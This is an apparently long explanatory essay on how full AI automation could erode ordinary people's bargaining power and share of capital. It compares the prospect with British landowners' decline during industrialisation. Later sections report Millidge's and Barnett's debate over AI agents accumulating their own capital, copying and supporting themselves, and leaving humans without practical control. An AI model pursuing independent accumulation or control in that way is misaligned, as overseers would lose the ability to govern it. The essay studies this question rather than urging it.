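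Laine argues that since the Industrial Revolution, states have competed better when their people were educated, prosperous and fairly free. Governments also have to respond when workers in an important industry go on strike. Duvenaud made a similar case in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks countries that gave citizens education and political power gained better armies and more productive economies. If AI did the work and the fighting, governments would lose that reason to look after people.

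Rich democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again and look after others who never could, so needing people's work can't be the only reason governments treat them well. Laine also gives some credit to moral change and to growing wealth, which AI would presumably increase. But pensioners can vote, and most of the workers who fund their pensions hope to draw one themselves. The treatment of pensioners is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if hardly anybody's work mattered.

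Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being needed, as long as they can cause enough disruption that others have to take them into account. This ability may remain widespread after labour loses its importance. They hope people will have enough of it to demand a say in laws and in who gets what, but not enough to bring society down. They compare popular power to physical fitness, which used to come from work. When work became less physical, people who wanted to stay fit had to go to the gym. Society may likewise have to deliberately create the popular power that employment used to provide. They consider this more realistic than trying to keep labour essential for ever.

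But governments can deal with disruption in ways that don't work against strikes. A state that needs its workers can't solve a strike by locking them up, because it would still lack their work. If it doesn't need them, it loses little by restricting anyone who might cause trouble. Duvenaud expects governments to do this. He argues that they can tolerate protesters who block roads today because most people have jobs and can't protest all day. If 30% or 40% of people had unlimited free time, a state that let them protest as effectively as they can now might collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely once nobody had to get to work. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support.

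Kulveit cites their essay as an example of the economics he criticises, though his objection is about property rather than disruption. He points out that a property right is often just a row in a database, and that it holds only while somebody has the power and the will to enforce it. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a shorter comment in which Kulveit mocks people who see that their labour may lose its value but assume that their shares in AI companies never will.

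The same objection applies to any rule that guarantees ordinary people a say. Today they can help to enforce such a rule by refusing to work, fight or police for a government that breaks it. If machines did all three, the rule would depend on whoever controlled the machines. Trammell and Patel regard sharing power as a political problem rather than a technological one, but people who are no longer needed would have less to bargain with in politics too. Laine therefore wants people to secure lasting protections while they still have leverage, which in the table means while the owners would still lose 40 in a strike.

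## Small shareholders in an automated economy

People who can no longer bargain as workers may still have an income if they own part of what replaced them. Many already own a little through shares or a pension. If AI raises the return on capital, these small shareholders will grow richer without working. Their share of all capital could still shrink if AI owners grow richer much faster.

Trammell and Patel forecast this in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. The title refers to the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations because rich people save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that AI will make his argument correct by turning capital and labour into gross substitutes. They expect almost everything to end up with the people who are richest when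 full automation arrives, or with their heirs, unless governments redistribute heavily. They don't predict when full automation will arrive.

### Who owns the shares now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and every kind of capital became equally productive, income would be about as unequal as wealth is today. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

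But rich and poor people own different things. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually their own home. A cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy, so Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little value from automation. They expect companies to gain much more, but few people own much of them. The first two columns below give their figures for shares in American public companies in 2023, and the third is calculated by division.

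| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all public shares | Average holding (national average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

The average household in the top 1% therefore owns about 2,700 times as much in shares as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, so they gain nothing from stock market growth, however fast it is.

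*The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports newer estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley that rank people by earnings instead. By these estimates, the top fifth of American earners hold 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households own directly. Their shares are worth $49.8 trillion, six times what they earn from work in a year. The bottom 40% hold $1.7 trillion, slightly less than one year's pay.

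At these ratios, shares would be a poor replacement for most people's wages. Someone whose shares are worth a year's pay would need a return of about 100% a year to replace that pay. Someone with six years' pay in shares would need about 17%. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% in a fully automated economy, so even 100% may not be absurd. But a worker who loses her job before returns reach the level she needs would have to sell her shares to pay the rent.

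### Why small holdings would fall behind

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had the same luck, each person's share of capital would stay constant. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. For it to keep rising, some people's capital has to keep growing faster than other people's:

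growth of a person's capital = return × part of the return reinvested

Rich people have historically saved more than poor people. Trammell and Patel don't think it matters much why, because in an economy where almost all income comes from capital, anyone who persistently saves more will eventually be among the richest. Today some people join the richest by starting companies, but they will no longer be able to if AI does entrepreneurs' work too. A family that spent its capital would then have no wages to rebuild it.

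Large investors may also earn better returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and he argued that big funds can pay for better managers and reach more kinds of investment. Access to young companies is especially important because some of the fastest growth happens while a company is still private, when its founders, early staff and a few large investors own it and the public can't buy in. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

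Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge. Small investors can't afford to investigate it, so they offer less for the shares than a large fund would. The company can't publish the details because rivals would copy them. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would also have little reason to pay to join a stock exchange to "get access to everyone else's nickels".

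Small investors get some of these gains indirectly, as when Microsoft, a public company, owns part of OpenAI. AI could also make it cheaper to value companies or pool small savings. Trammell and Patel think the gap in returns may narrow, but they doubt it will disappear. The rise from 8% to 19% is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures where capital is, not what it earns. Many private companies also fail. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want to catch up with the richest to take unusual risks, but warn that these readers will probably go bust.

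### Thirty years at 10% and 20%

An invented example shows how quickly a gap in returns changes people's shares of capital. Small savers start with 10% of all capital and earn 10% a year, while large owners start with 90% and earn 20%. Both reinvest everything.

| Year | Small savers' capital | Large owners' capital | Small savers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 26 | 557 | 4.4% |
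| 20 | 67 | 3,450 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 174 | 21,364 | 0.8% |

After 30 years, the small savers are about 17 times richer and own about 0.8% of total wealth. If prices haven't changed, they can buy 17 times as much of anything factories can make more of.

The small savers have lost a great deal compared with the 2,374 they would have had at a 20% return, which is nearly 14 times what they have. Kulveit and colleagues used this kind of baseline when they counted humanity's missed potential as a loss. But missing out on a high return differs from losing money to someone else. If a private fund pays for a new medicine that nobody else would have financed, the fund's capital grows and the small savers are no worse off. However, Trammell and Patel point out that young companies grow largely by taking customers from established ones, and the companies whose shares the public can buy are mainly established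 ones. The large owners' extra return may therefore come partly out of the small savers' 10%.

The same table would result if the small savers earned 20% like everyone else but spent half of that return every year. Their capital would still grow by 10% a year and they would still end up with 0.8% of the total, but they would also have had 30 years of spending. A falling share of capital can therefore reflect either poor investment opportunities or a preference for spending, and only poor opportunities give small savers much reason to complain.

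Some benefits of owning capital depend on how large a share of the total a person owns. A group whose stake in a company falls from 10% to 0.8% loses most of its ability to swing a shareholder vote, however much its shares are worth. Political influence may work in a similar way if rich people spend their wealth on it. Relative wealth also affects who can buy things in fixed supply, which include some of the things people most want.

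### When everyone wants the same land

The following numbers are again an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that total income grows 1,000-fold while one person's income grows tenfold. The amount of land stays the same, everyone keeps spending the same fraction of their income on renting it, and manufactured goods cost what they did before. Spending on land rises 1,000-fold, so the rent of each acre does too. The person has only ten times as much to spend on it:

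land the person can rent (before = 1) = growth of own income ÷ growth of total income = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1/100

The person can buy ten times as many manufactured goods as before but rent only a hundredth as much land. The amount of land they can rent falls in exactly the same proportion as their share of total income.

Whether they are better off overall depends on how much they care about land. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, the consumer's version of the production formula that gave labour a constant share, people always spend the same fraction of their income on each kind of good. If that fraction is *a* for land, then

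living standard = land^*a* × manufactured goods^(1 − *a*)

Putting in 1/100 for land and 10 for manufactured goods gives 10^(1 − 3*a*). This equals 1, meaning no change, when *a* is one third.

| Part of spending that goes on land | Living standard afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| One third | 1 |
| 50% | 0.3 |

The person is therefore worse off if land takes more than a third of their spending. The threshold depends on the two growth rates. The small savers in the previous table became 17 times richer while total wealth grew about 215-fold. If everyone's spending rose in line with their wealth, the small savers could rent 8% as much land as before, but would be worse off overall only if land took more than about 53% of their spending.

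By this measure most people would gain, at least for a long time. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, though the share is much higher if it includes urban land. They expect the share to rise towards 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. They also doubt that the very rich will bid for ordinary places. They suggest that "quadrillionaires" might compete for the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in the houses around Kansas City, and that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If so, small shareholders could still afford to live in their neighbourhoods long after the best beaches had become too expensive for them.

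In another respect, the formula overstates how well off people would be, because it lets gadgets make up for almost any loss of space. Suppose someone spent 20% of their income on renting 100 square metres. Under the assumptions above, the same 20% now rents one square metre. Even if they spent their whole income on land, they could rent only five square metres, whereas before they could have rented 500. Nobody can live on one square metre, even with ten times as many appliances. People can build upwards, AI might make more land usable, and a person who already owned the plot could stay there. But a tenant who couldn't avoid the higher rent would lose absolute capability, because they could no longer afford a place to live, whatever else they gave up.

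### Needing more because others have more

The economist Amartya Sen's *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) described this kind of loss decades earlier. It distinguishes having less than others from achieving less in absolute terms as a result. Sen's example is also a beach, but in his case the scarce thing is information. A person who knows of a beach that nobody else has found can enjoy it in peace. She may not care about being better informed than other people, but the beach stays empty only as long as she is.

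Sen was writing about how to define poverty in rich countries. By a fixed standard, 31% of working-class families in York were poor in 1936 and less than 3% in 1951. That suggested poverty had almost disappeared, yet many people in Britain still lacked what they saw as necessities, so some researchers began to define poverty by comparison with the rest of society. Sen welcomed the attention this brought to people in need, but he thought a purely relative definition absurd. It could miss a famine that made everyone hungry, like the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45. It could also count a man as poor because he could afford only one Cadillac a day when his neighbours could afford two.

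His solution was to treat poverty as absolute in what people are able to do, but often relative in the goods they need to do it. He took an example from Adam Smith, who wrote that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in eighteenth-century England because even poor people would be ashamed to appear in public without them. The need was absolute in that they had to avoid shame altogether, not just be less ashamed than others. In a richer society, avoiding shame takes more goods.

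Sen's other examples involve practical difficulties rather than shame. Where most families own cars, buses may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around. Where most people have freezers, food shops may change in ways that make life hard for anyone without one. A child may need a television to follow school lessons in a rich country but not in a poor one. Unlike land, all these goods can become more plentiful, so a falling share can harm people even when nothing is in fixed supply.

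A shrinking share of wealth shuts small shareholders out of ordinary life only if the cost of taking part rises faster than their income. Suppose a small shareholder's income rises from 100 to 1,000, and the goods needed to take part used to cost 50. If those goods now cost 400, the shareholder has 600 left over, up from 50. If they cost 1,200, the shareholder can no longer afford to do things that anyone could do before.

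Much depends on who has grown richer. Bus services decline when most families drive, but a few families with private jets would hardly affect them. If nearly all the gains went to a small number of AI owners, the customs and services that ordinary people rely on might hardly change. Sen's kind of loss is more likely when most of society gets richer and leaves a minority behind. Rents could still rise, because a few buyers with enough money can push up the price of land that everybody wants.

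### Minding the gap itself

Some people might object to a smaller share even if they lost no land, votes or bus service as a result. *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) reports a survey that asked people to choose between having more than others and having more in absolute terms but less than others. For example, they could have an income of $50,000 when others have $25,000, or $100,000 when others have $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, the survey had 12 questions and went to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. On income, 48% chose the lower amount that put them ahead of others.

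Survey respondents cared much more about relative position for some things than for others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that it mattered most for attractiveness and intelligence and least for holidays. In their 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the things people compared least, and age, gender and income had no significant influence on the answers. Small shareholders would thus have less reason to care about other people's gains if their own came mainly as better medicine and more free time than if their own came as bigger houses.

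Later studies measured how much people would pay for a slightly better position by giving them more varied choices, since a choice between two invented worlds can't show this. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* attributed about 45% of the benefit of a higher income to the improvement in relative income.

*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller number from a much larger test. It surveyed 4,934 Americans in 2021 and 2022 about income, school grades or car safety. In the income version, each option specified a person's own income, the country's average income and what other people believed the person earned. Participants knew that prices and everything else would be the same across the options. In the main experiment, they won a bonus for guessing which option most other participants would choose,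 so nobody had to admit to a vain preference of their own.

Bottan and colleagues found that people would, on average, give up 0.164% of their income to make the average income 1% lower, and 0.259% to make others think they earned 1% more. After separating these motives, they found no clear sign that people valued being richer than others when nobody else knew about it. At the upper end of their estimate, this private satisfaction mattered only 19.3% as much as looking rich.

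If the same trade-off held for very large changes, a 1,000-fold rise in average income would feel as bad as dividing one's own income by about 3.1. The person in the land example, whose income rose tenfold, would feel as though it had risen 3.2-fold while everyone else's stayed the same, which is still a large gain despite falling behind. This calculation goes far beyond the evidence, though, since the survey's incomes ranged only from $10,000 to $60,000.

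Another reason for caution is that asking people to guess what others would choose reveals their own preferences only if they assume others are like them. When Bottan and colleagues asked directly, people said on average that they would rather look poorer. Participants also disagreed with each other. An estimated 41.4% preferred a higher average income, perhaps because richer neighbours can pay for better public services. For grades and car safety, people on average wanted others to do better too.

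It is also hard to separate a dislike of being behind from the practical disadvantages of being behind, which Frank stresses too in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* Bottan and colleagues tested whether participants understood that houses would not cost more in the richer country, but only 69% answered at least two of the three questions correctly at the first attempt, so some may have been worrying about rent rather than status.

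Whether small shareholders feel poor also depends on whom they compare themselves with. Later research by Solnick, which the University of Vermont summarises as "just ahead of the Joneses", suggested that Americans want to be slightly better off than their neighbours. A small shareholder who lives among other small shareholders might not feel poor, even when the whole group owns 0.8% of the capital.

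### Arguments about moons and galaxies

The technology analyst Ben Thompson is less sure that people will compare themselves only with their neighbours. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he recalls that his first flight, at about ten, gave him some status in his small Wisconsin town because many of his friends had never flown. A child there today can see private jets on Instagram. Thompson thinks technology has made people much richer but also made them feel worse off, because they now compare themselves with the whole world. He adds that if rich people left to explore other galaxies, those who stayed would at least not see them.

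Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel worry too much about ownership. He argues that if robots can do everything, then everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. But the fact that robots can do everything doesn't mean anyone will have them work for people who can't pay. Thompson's argument works only if those people have some way to get an income.

Thompson disputes the forecast that automation will leave people without wages. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and people moved into better-paid work that nobody had imagined. He expects this to happen again because people want things from other people, including art, company and podcasts. If he is right, small shareholders will have wages as well as dividends. He also finds it implausible that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and today's property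 laws.

Zvi Mowshowitz develops that last objection. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, calling it "basic math", but he lists several premises they leave unstated. Humans must survive and remain the main owners of capital, even though AI systems might come to own it themselves. Humans must invest sensibly in a world where AI outthinks them, and, as Kulveit also objected, others must keep respecting their property. *On owning galaxies* similarly blames a lack of imagination for the belief that people will one day exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies.

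Small shareholders can take no comfort from these doubts about the forecast. Someone who owns 0.8% of a thriving economy still has a large income. If property rights fail and nobody honours those shares, the owner loses that income entirely, so the loss is absolute from the start and not only relative.

Zvi disagrees with Patel about whether shares would matter if the forecast came true. Zvi says Patel thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if other people could have a real income of $10 million a year. Zvi would happily take 1,000 times his present wealth and an end to ageing while others owned the galaxies. He also cites a review of many studies which found that economic inequality is not in itself associated with poor well-being or mental health. Those studies cover societies where people can still earn a living by working,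 so they provide little evidence about one where nobody can.

He does take one concern seriously, that great wealth turns into power over others, so his acceptance of the bargain depends on stable politics. If politics were unstable, the galaxy owners could dominate, in Bales's sense, a person with $10 million a year, and Patel's objection to the owners' share would be about security as well as fairness.

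In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the fear among well-off people in Silicon Valley that they have only a few years to get rich before they join a "permanent underclass". He thinks AI will most probably lead either to annihilation or to plenty for everyone, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" in which a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he says, people would be fine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander thinks the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander would rather people spent these years doing something that history will remember.

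The serious point behind the joke about the moon is that even a tiny fraction of a vast fortune would be enough for everybody. But in the joke the moon is a gift. People would have it because one rich man had made a promise and kept it, and the other oligarchs may have promised nothing. Alexander's argument is strongest against those who would spend their lives trying to own a moon 20% bigger than their neighbour's, and weaker for people who start with no shares and would depend on such gifts for food.

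### Raising incomes and restoring shares

Governments could make the gift compulsory, and Zvi thinks a very small tax would keep everyone in great comfort. The land example supports this for manufactured goods. Suppose the person there started with the average income. Their income is now 10, while the average is 1,000. A tax of 1% on all incomes, shared out equally, would cost this person 0.1 and pay them 10. They would end up with 19.9, almost double.

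The same tax would help very little with land, since the person could rent about 2% of what they had before instead of 1%. To rent all of it again, they would need the average income of 1,000, so taxes would have to make everyone's income equal. Redistribution can therefore make people comfortable at little cost, but it can't restore their access to land and other things in fixed supply without restoring their share of total income.

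Trammell and Patel do want to restore shares, partly so that ordinary people keep some power. Their main proposal is a progressive tax on capital. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, and requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount each year so that their capital can't grow without limit. Other proposals would reduce the gap in returns, such as letting banks invest ordinary savings more freely, or taxing private companies more than public ones so that more of them go public. In the 30-year example, closing the gap completely would have kept the small savers at 10%, but it would not have helped people with no savings.

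Where growth comes from accumulating capital, these taxes would slow it by discouraging saving, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality. Owners may also invest elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, all new investment might go to the other. With a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would then have twice as much of the capital in about a decade. With a return of 100%, this would take no more than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think that a heavy tax on capital would need almost worldwide agreement. A 1% tax would give owners much less reason to move their investments, so a government acting alone might be able to use one to keep its citizens rich, but not to keep their share from falling.

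## British landowners during industrialisation

Owners of capital have lost their dominant economic position before. In the early eighteenth century, farmland was Britain's main form of capital, and the families who owned most of it also ran the country's politics. By the middle of the twentieth century, they owned a small share of a much richer economy and had lost control of Parliament.

People who disagree about AI use these families as a precedent. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that even if humans own all the capital when AI takes over the work, they may lose their position in much the same way. Matthew Barnett replies that aristocrats didn't need to become poorer for other people to gain, so a similar decline for humans might be acceptable. David Duvenaud believes the aristocrats did end up a little poorer. Historians have found some evidence for each of these views,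 but from different periods.

### Richer while land mattered less

The great landowners prospered during the first century of industrialisation. Farming made huge profits during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815. According to the historian Eric Evans, owners of more than 10,000 acres strengthened their position, largely at the expense of the gentry and smaller landowners. By 1873, some 7,000 people in a population of 32 million owned over 80% of the land in the United Kingdom.

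Their wealth also grew faster than most people's. *Unequal English Wealth since 1670* (Lindert, 1986) estimates the wealth of each class from thousands of records of what people owned at death. Between 1740 and the 1870s, merchants and people with landed titles built up wealth much faster than shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers, who also gained. Over the same period, land's share of national wealth and income fell because other kinds of capital grew faster. A few families held most of the land, so its falling share reduced inequality by about as much as the widening gaps between classes increased it. The richest 5% of households owned 73% of all wealth in 1670 and 74% in 1875.

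Landowners' share of wealth probably fell less than land's did, because they owned more than farmland. Some had coal under their land or towns spreading across it, and others bought company shares. Until the 1870s, titled families were pulling further ahead of most of the population, so if they were falling behind anyone, it was the most successful merchants and manufacturers.

Landowners could suffer a political defeat without losing money. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept out cheap foreign grain. According to a 1963 Spectator review of two histories of landed society, the end of protection even helped landowners in the short run.

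### Cheap wheat and the secret ballot

From the 1870s, American wheat, foreign wool and refrigerated food reduced what British farmers could charge, and therefore what they could pay landowners in rent. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the 15 or 20 years after 1878, in some cases by half. Farmland prices, which had risen for most of the century, fell by almost two-thirds by the early 1900s. A family that lived only on farm rents became poorer in absolute terms.

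Peers as a whole seem to have coped better. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, the official valuations of what people leave when they die, for all traceable hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not fall during the farm depression, either in real terms or relative to the rest of the country. Many peers may already have moved money into shares and business, but the records don't list what each peer owned.

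The figures also leave out settled land, which an heir could use but not freely sell. Most of the great estates were settled, so a peer's own savings could hold steady while his family's estate lost much of its value. The records show that peers weren't running out of money, but are weak evidence about what happened to the estates.

Landowners' political losses are clearer. Until 1872 people voted in public, so a landlord could see whether his tenants had voted as he wished. The secret ballot ended this, and an 1884 law gave many farm workers the vote. In 1909 the House of Lords, where hereditary peers had a large majority, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The Parliament Act of 1911 stopped the Lords from blocking such bills and let them delay most others for only about two years. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* attributes much of the aristocracy's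 lost influence to these limits and to the growth of new political parties.

Landed families had also filled most cabinet posts for much of the nineteenth century. No prime minister has governed from the Lords since Lord Salisbury retired in 1902, except Alec Douglas-Home for his first few days in office in 1963. The Labour cabinet of 1924 included former miners. The number of posts hardly grew, so each one that went to a lawyer or a trade unionist left one fewer for landowners, however rich they were.

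### Death duties, land sales and a partial recovery

The modern tax on inherited estates began in 1894, with a top rate of 8% on those worth more than £1 million. The top rate doubled from 20% to 40% just after the First World War and peaked at 80% after the Second. Three successive inheritances taxed at 40% would leave a family with about 22% of the part of its fortune taxed at that rate, and a single inheritance taxed at 80% would leave 20%.

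Many families sold land. Nairn's *Landed England* cites Thompson's estimate that as much as a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the First World War, the greatest transfer since the dissolution of the monasteries in the sixteenth century. Many of the buyers were tenants who already farmed the land.

Selling land didn't have to make a family poorer. In the 1920s, by Thompson's figures, land brought in about 3% of its value each year, while shares and bonds paid 7% or 8%. A family that sold a £100,000 estate could raise its income from £3,000 a year to at least £7,000. But it gave up its authority over the tenants and missed a later rise in farmland prices, which grew at least sixfold in real terms between the 1930s and the 1970s.

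Peers still became much poorer on average. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* uses the probate research to show that their mean wealth, in modern money, fell from over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War. The mean was back up to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, but only the richest peers shared in this recovery.

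Historians disagree about when the decline began. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, date it to the years after the First World War, whereas the 2022 study found no serious decline until the Second. The date depends partly on whether researchers sort peers by the year they took their titles, which puts the break in 1922, or by the year they died, which puts it in 1935. Between the wars, new peerages for businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, also hid some of the fall.

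The researchers convert old fortunes into modern money in two ways:

real wealth = wealth at death × rise in prices since then

relative wealth = wealth at death × rise in income per person since then

If a family's real fortune stays the same while average income grows fivefold, its relative wealth falls to a fifth. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* finds that peers' wealth has returned to its Victorian level in real but not relative terms.

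Relative wealth matters for more than status because it roughly measures how much of other people's time a fortune can buy. Allen (2017), in *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution*, notes that in a survey of England in 1688, lords' households averaged 40 people, most of them servants. As workers became able to earn more elsewhere, a lord needed more money to employ the same staff, so a landowner whose fortune still bought as many goods as before could lose the ability to run a great house. Humans who fell behind AI systems might not suffer this loss, since machines could do the housework.

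| Period | Landowners' wealth | Their position relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1740 to the 1870s | Rose | Ahead of most people, although land's share of wealth fell |
| 1870s to 1914 | Farm rents and land prices fell, but peers' personal wealth did not | Lost control of elections and the Lords' veto |
| 1920s to the 1970s | Fell sharply | Fell, along with the rest of the rich |
| 1980s to 2018 | Recovered on average, mainly at the top | Still far below the Victorian level |

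In the twentieth century, landowners and industrialists both lost ground to the rest of the population, which now had the votes to tax them. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of its wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton find that peers' fortunes followed those of the rich in general, though peers' relative wealth may have fallen somewhat faster. Part of the recorded fall is due to tax avoidance. The economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that 20% to 32% of the decline in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992 came from assets they hid from the records, for example in trusts.

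The timing fits the fear that people who lose relative power can then lose wealth in absolute terms. Peers lost their veto over taxes in 1911, and the heaviest taxes came later. Peers who took their titles after the top rate doubled in 1920 left much smaller fortunes than those who took them before. But the First World War led governments in several countries to tax the rich more, so British peers might have paid heavy taxes even if they had kept their veto.

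### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

Millidge imagines an economy in which AI agents do most of the work and can earn money and own property. Humans start with all the capital, and everyone obeys the law. He still expects the human share to shrink, partly because new technology changes what counts as capital. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and were easier to expand, so industrialists who started with little could overtake families who had owned land for centuries. Future capital might consist of computing power, AI systems or things nobody can yet name.

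Owners could try to protect themselves by spreading their investments across the economy. Millidge thinks this is very difficult during rapid change, because most of the growth happens in new private firms, which small shareholders already find hard to buy into. A good new firm may not need outsiders' money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits, and founders of internet companies have done something similar.

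British history supports his point about the form of capital more than his point about the difficulty of switching. Land's share of wealth fell, but Bond and Morton infer from peers' steady fortunes during the farm depression that many had already invested elsewhere. Landowners had several generations to switch, while AI might leave today's owners much less time.

Owners also rarely capture all the value that their property helps to create. Suppose three industrialists each want to rent a factory site, and the sites would be worth £100, £60 and £30 a year to them, while a farmer would pay £10 for any of the sites. The table shows what happens under different conditions.

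| | Rent per site | Landlords collect | Industrialists keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One landlord who knows what each site is worth | £100, £60 and £30 | £190 | nothing |
| One landlord who must charge everyone the same | £60 (the third doesn't build) | £120 | £40 |
| Many landlords who compete | £10 | £30 | £160 |

Millidge argues that landlords once took nearly all the surplus from tenant farmers because they knew what a field would yield and the tenants had few alternatives to renting one. Industrialists, however, knew more about their factories than landlords did. In Allen's accounts of English agriculture, 46% of farm income went to land, 39% to labour and 15% to other capital. This fits Millidge's description only if the other 54% was little more than farmers and labourers needed to live and keep the farm going. In his AI economy, the agents would be in the industrialists' position and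 could build up their own capital from whatever human owners failed to charge for.

Managers may also know far more about a business than its owners do. Great landowners already depended on professional stewards, but a landlord who knew nothing about farming could still check that the rent had arrived. A shareholder in an AI-run company may have no idea whether it could have paid them more or what else it might have done. Millidge therefore thinks humans could lose practical control long before they lose most of their property.

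### One per cent a round

Even a small leak to newcomers adds up. In the simplest version of Millidge's argument, newcomers gain a fixed fraction of the original owners' capital in every round of growth:

original owners' share = (1 − leak)^rounds

original owners' wealth = their share × (1 + growth)^rounds

With a leak of 1% a round, the original owners hold half of all capital after 69 rounds. If the economy grows by 5% a round, total capital is then about 29 times larger, so the owners are still about 14 times as rich as they were at the start. They become poorer in absolute terms only if the leak is more than about 4.8% a round.

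Millidge suspects that existing owners receive less than half of the value in today's economy. People who start companies mostly create new value rather than take old property, so it makes more sense to suppose that half of the growth in each round goes to others. The owners' original capital then grows by 2.5% a round instead of 5%. If they instead lost half of everything they had in each round, they would be ruined almost at once.

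| What goes to newcomers in each round | Owners' share after 69 rounds | Owners' wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all the owners' capital | 50% | 14 |
| 3% of all the owners' capital | 12% | 3.5 |
| 10% of all the owners' capital | 0.07% | 0.02 |
| Half of the growth on the owners' capital | 19% | 5.5 |

If owners lose only part of the new growth to others, their share of wealth falls but they never become poorer. This is roughly what happened to landowners before the 1870s. New competitors can also reduce the value of existing capital, as American wheat did to British farms, and then owners become poorer in absolute terms. The calculation also assumes that owners reinvest all their income, whereas aristocrats spent much of theirs.

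Sixty-nine rounds take 69 years if each lasts a year, and more than 1,700 years if each lasts a 25-year generation. Millidge expects faster growth to shorten the rounds, because new firms replace old ones more quickly.

British fortunes have faded slowly. Clark and Cummins (2014) followed families with rare surnames between 1858 and 2012, and found that a family's wealth still correlated somewhat with its ancestors' wealth five generations earlier. They estimate that about 70% to 75% of a family's wealth advantage passes to the next generation, on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference in wealth counts the same. At that rate, a family 100 times as rich as a typical one could expect its descendants to be two or three times as rich as a typical family after five generations. The period's great economic and social changes had surprisingly little effect on this rate. This slow decline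 is only weak evidence against Millidge's claim about speed, because Britain never grew nearly as fast as the economy he has in mind.

### Who gained when the aristocrats declined

Millidge accepts that people might live far better while their share of wealth falls towards zero. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. But he wants humans to keep control of the future, so he would prevent AI systems from becoming independent agents that can copy themselves and support themselves economically.

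Barnett agreed with nearly all of Millidge's main points but thought the outcome might be good. In his replies to Millidge and in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that the aristocracy consisted of individuals rather than a single body with an interest in keeping everyone else down. Many of them probably gained from industry, and some became industrialists. Most people were not aristocrats, and industrialisation made them better off too.

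His argument that aristocrats didn't have to lose works well until 1914, but the peers of the mid-twentieth century had far smaller fortunes than their predecessors. Better medicine and easier travel may still have made their lives better overall, though they lost wealth as well as rank. Their history shows that a declining group can stay rich for a long time and still lose much of its wealth later.

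Barnett's argument also depends on who gains. When British landowners lost influence over elections, farm workers could vote as they chose. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI systems may also have interests that count morally, and that the important distinction is between minds that can feel and those that can't, rather than between humans and machines. He thinks people could let AI systems pursue their own goals, as parents do with children who grow up, as long as the systems are peaceful and obey the law. If he is wrong about their moral standing, the wealth AI systems accumulate would benefit nobody unless some of it reached humans.

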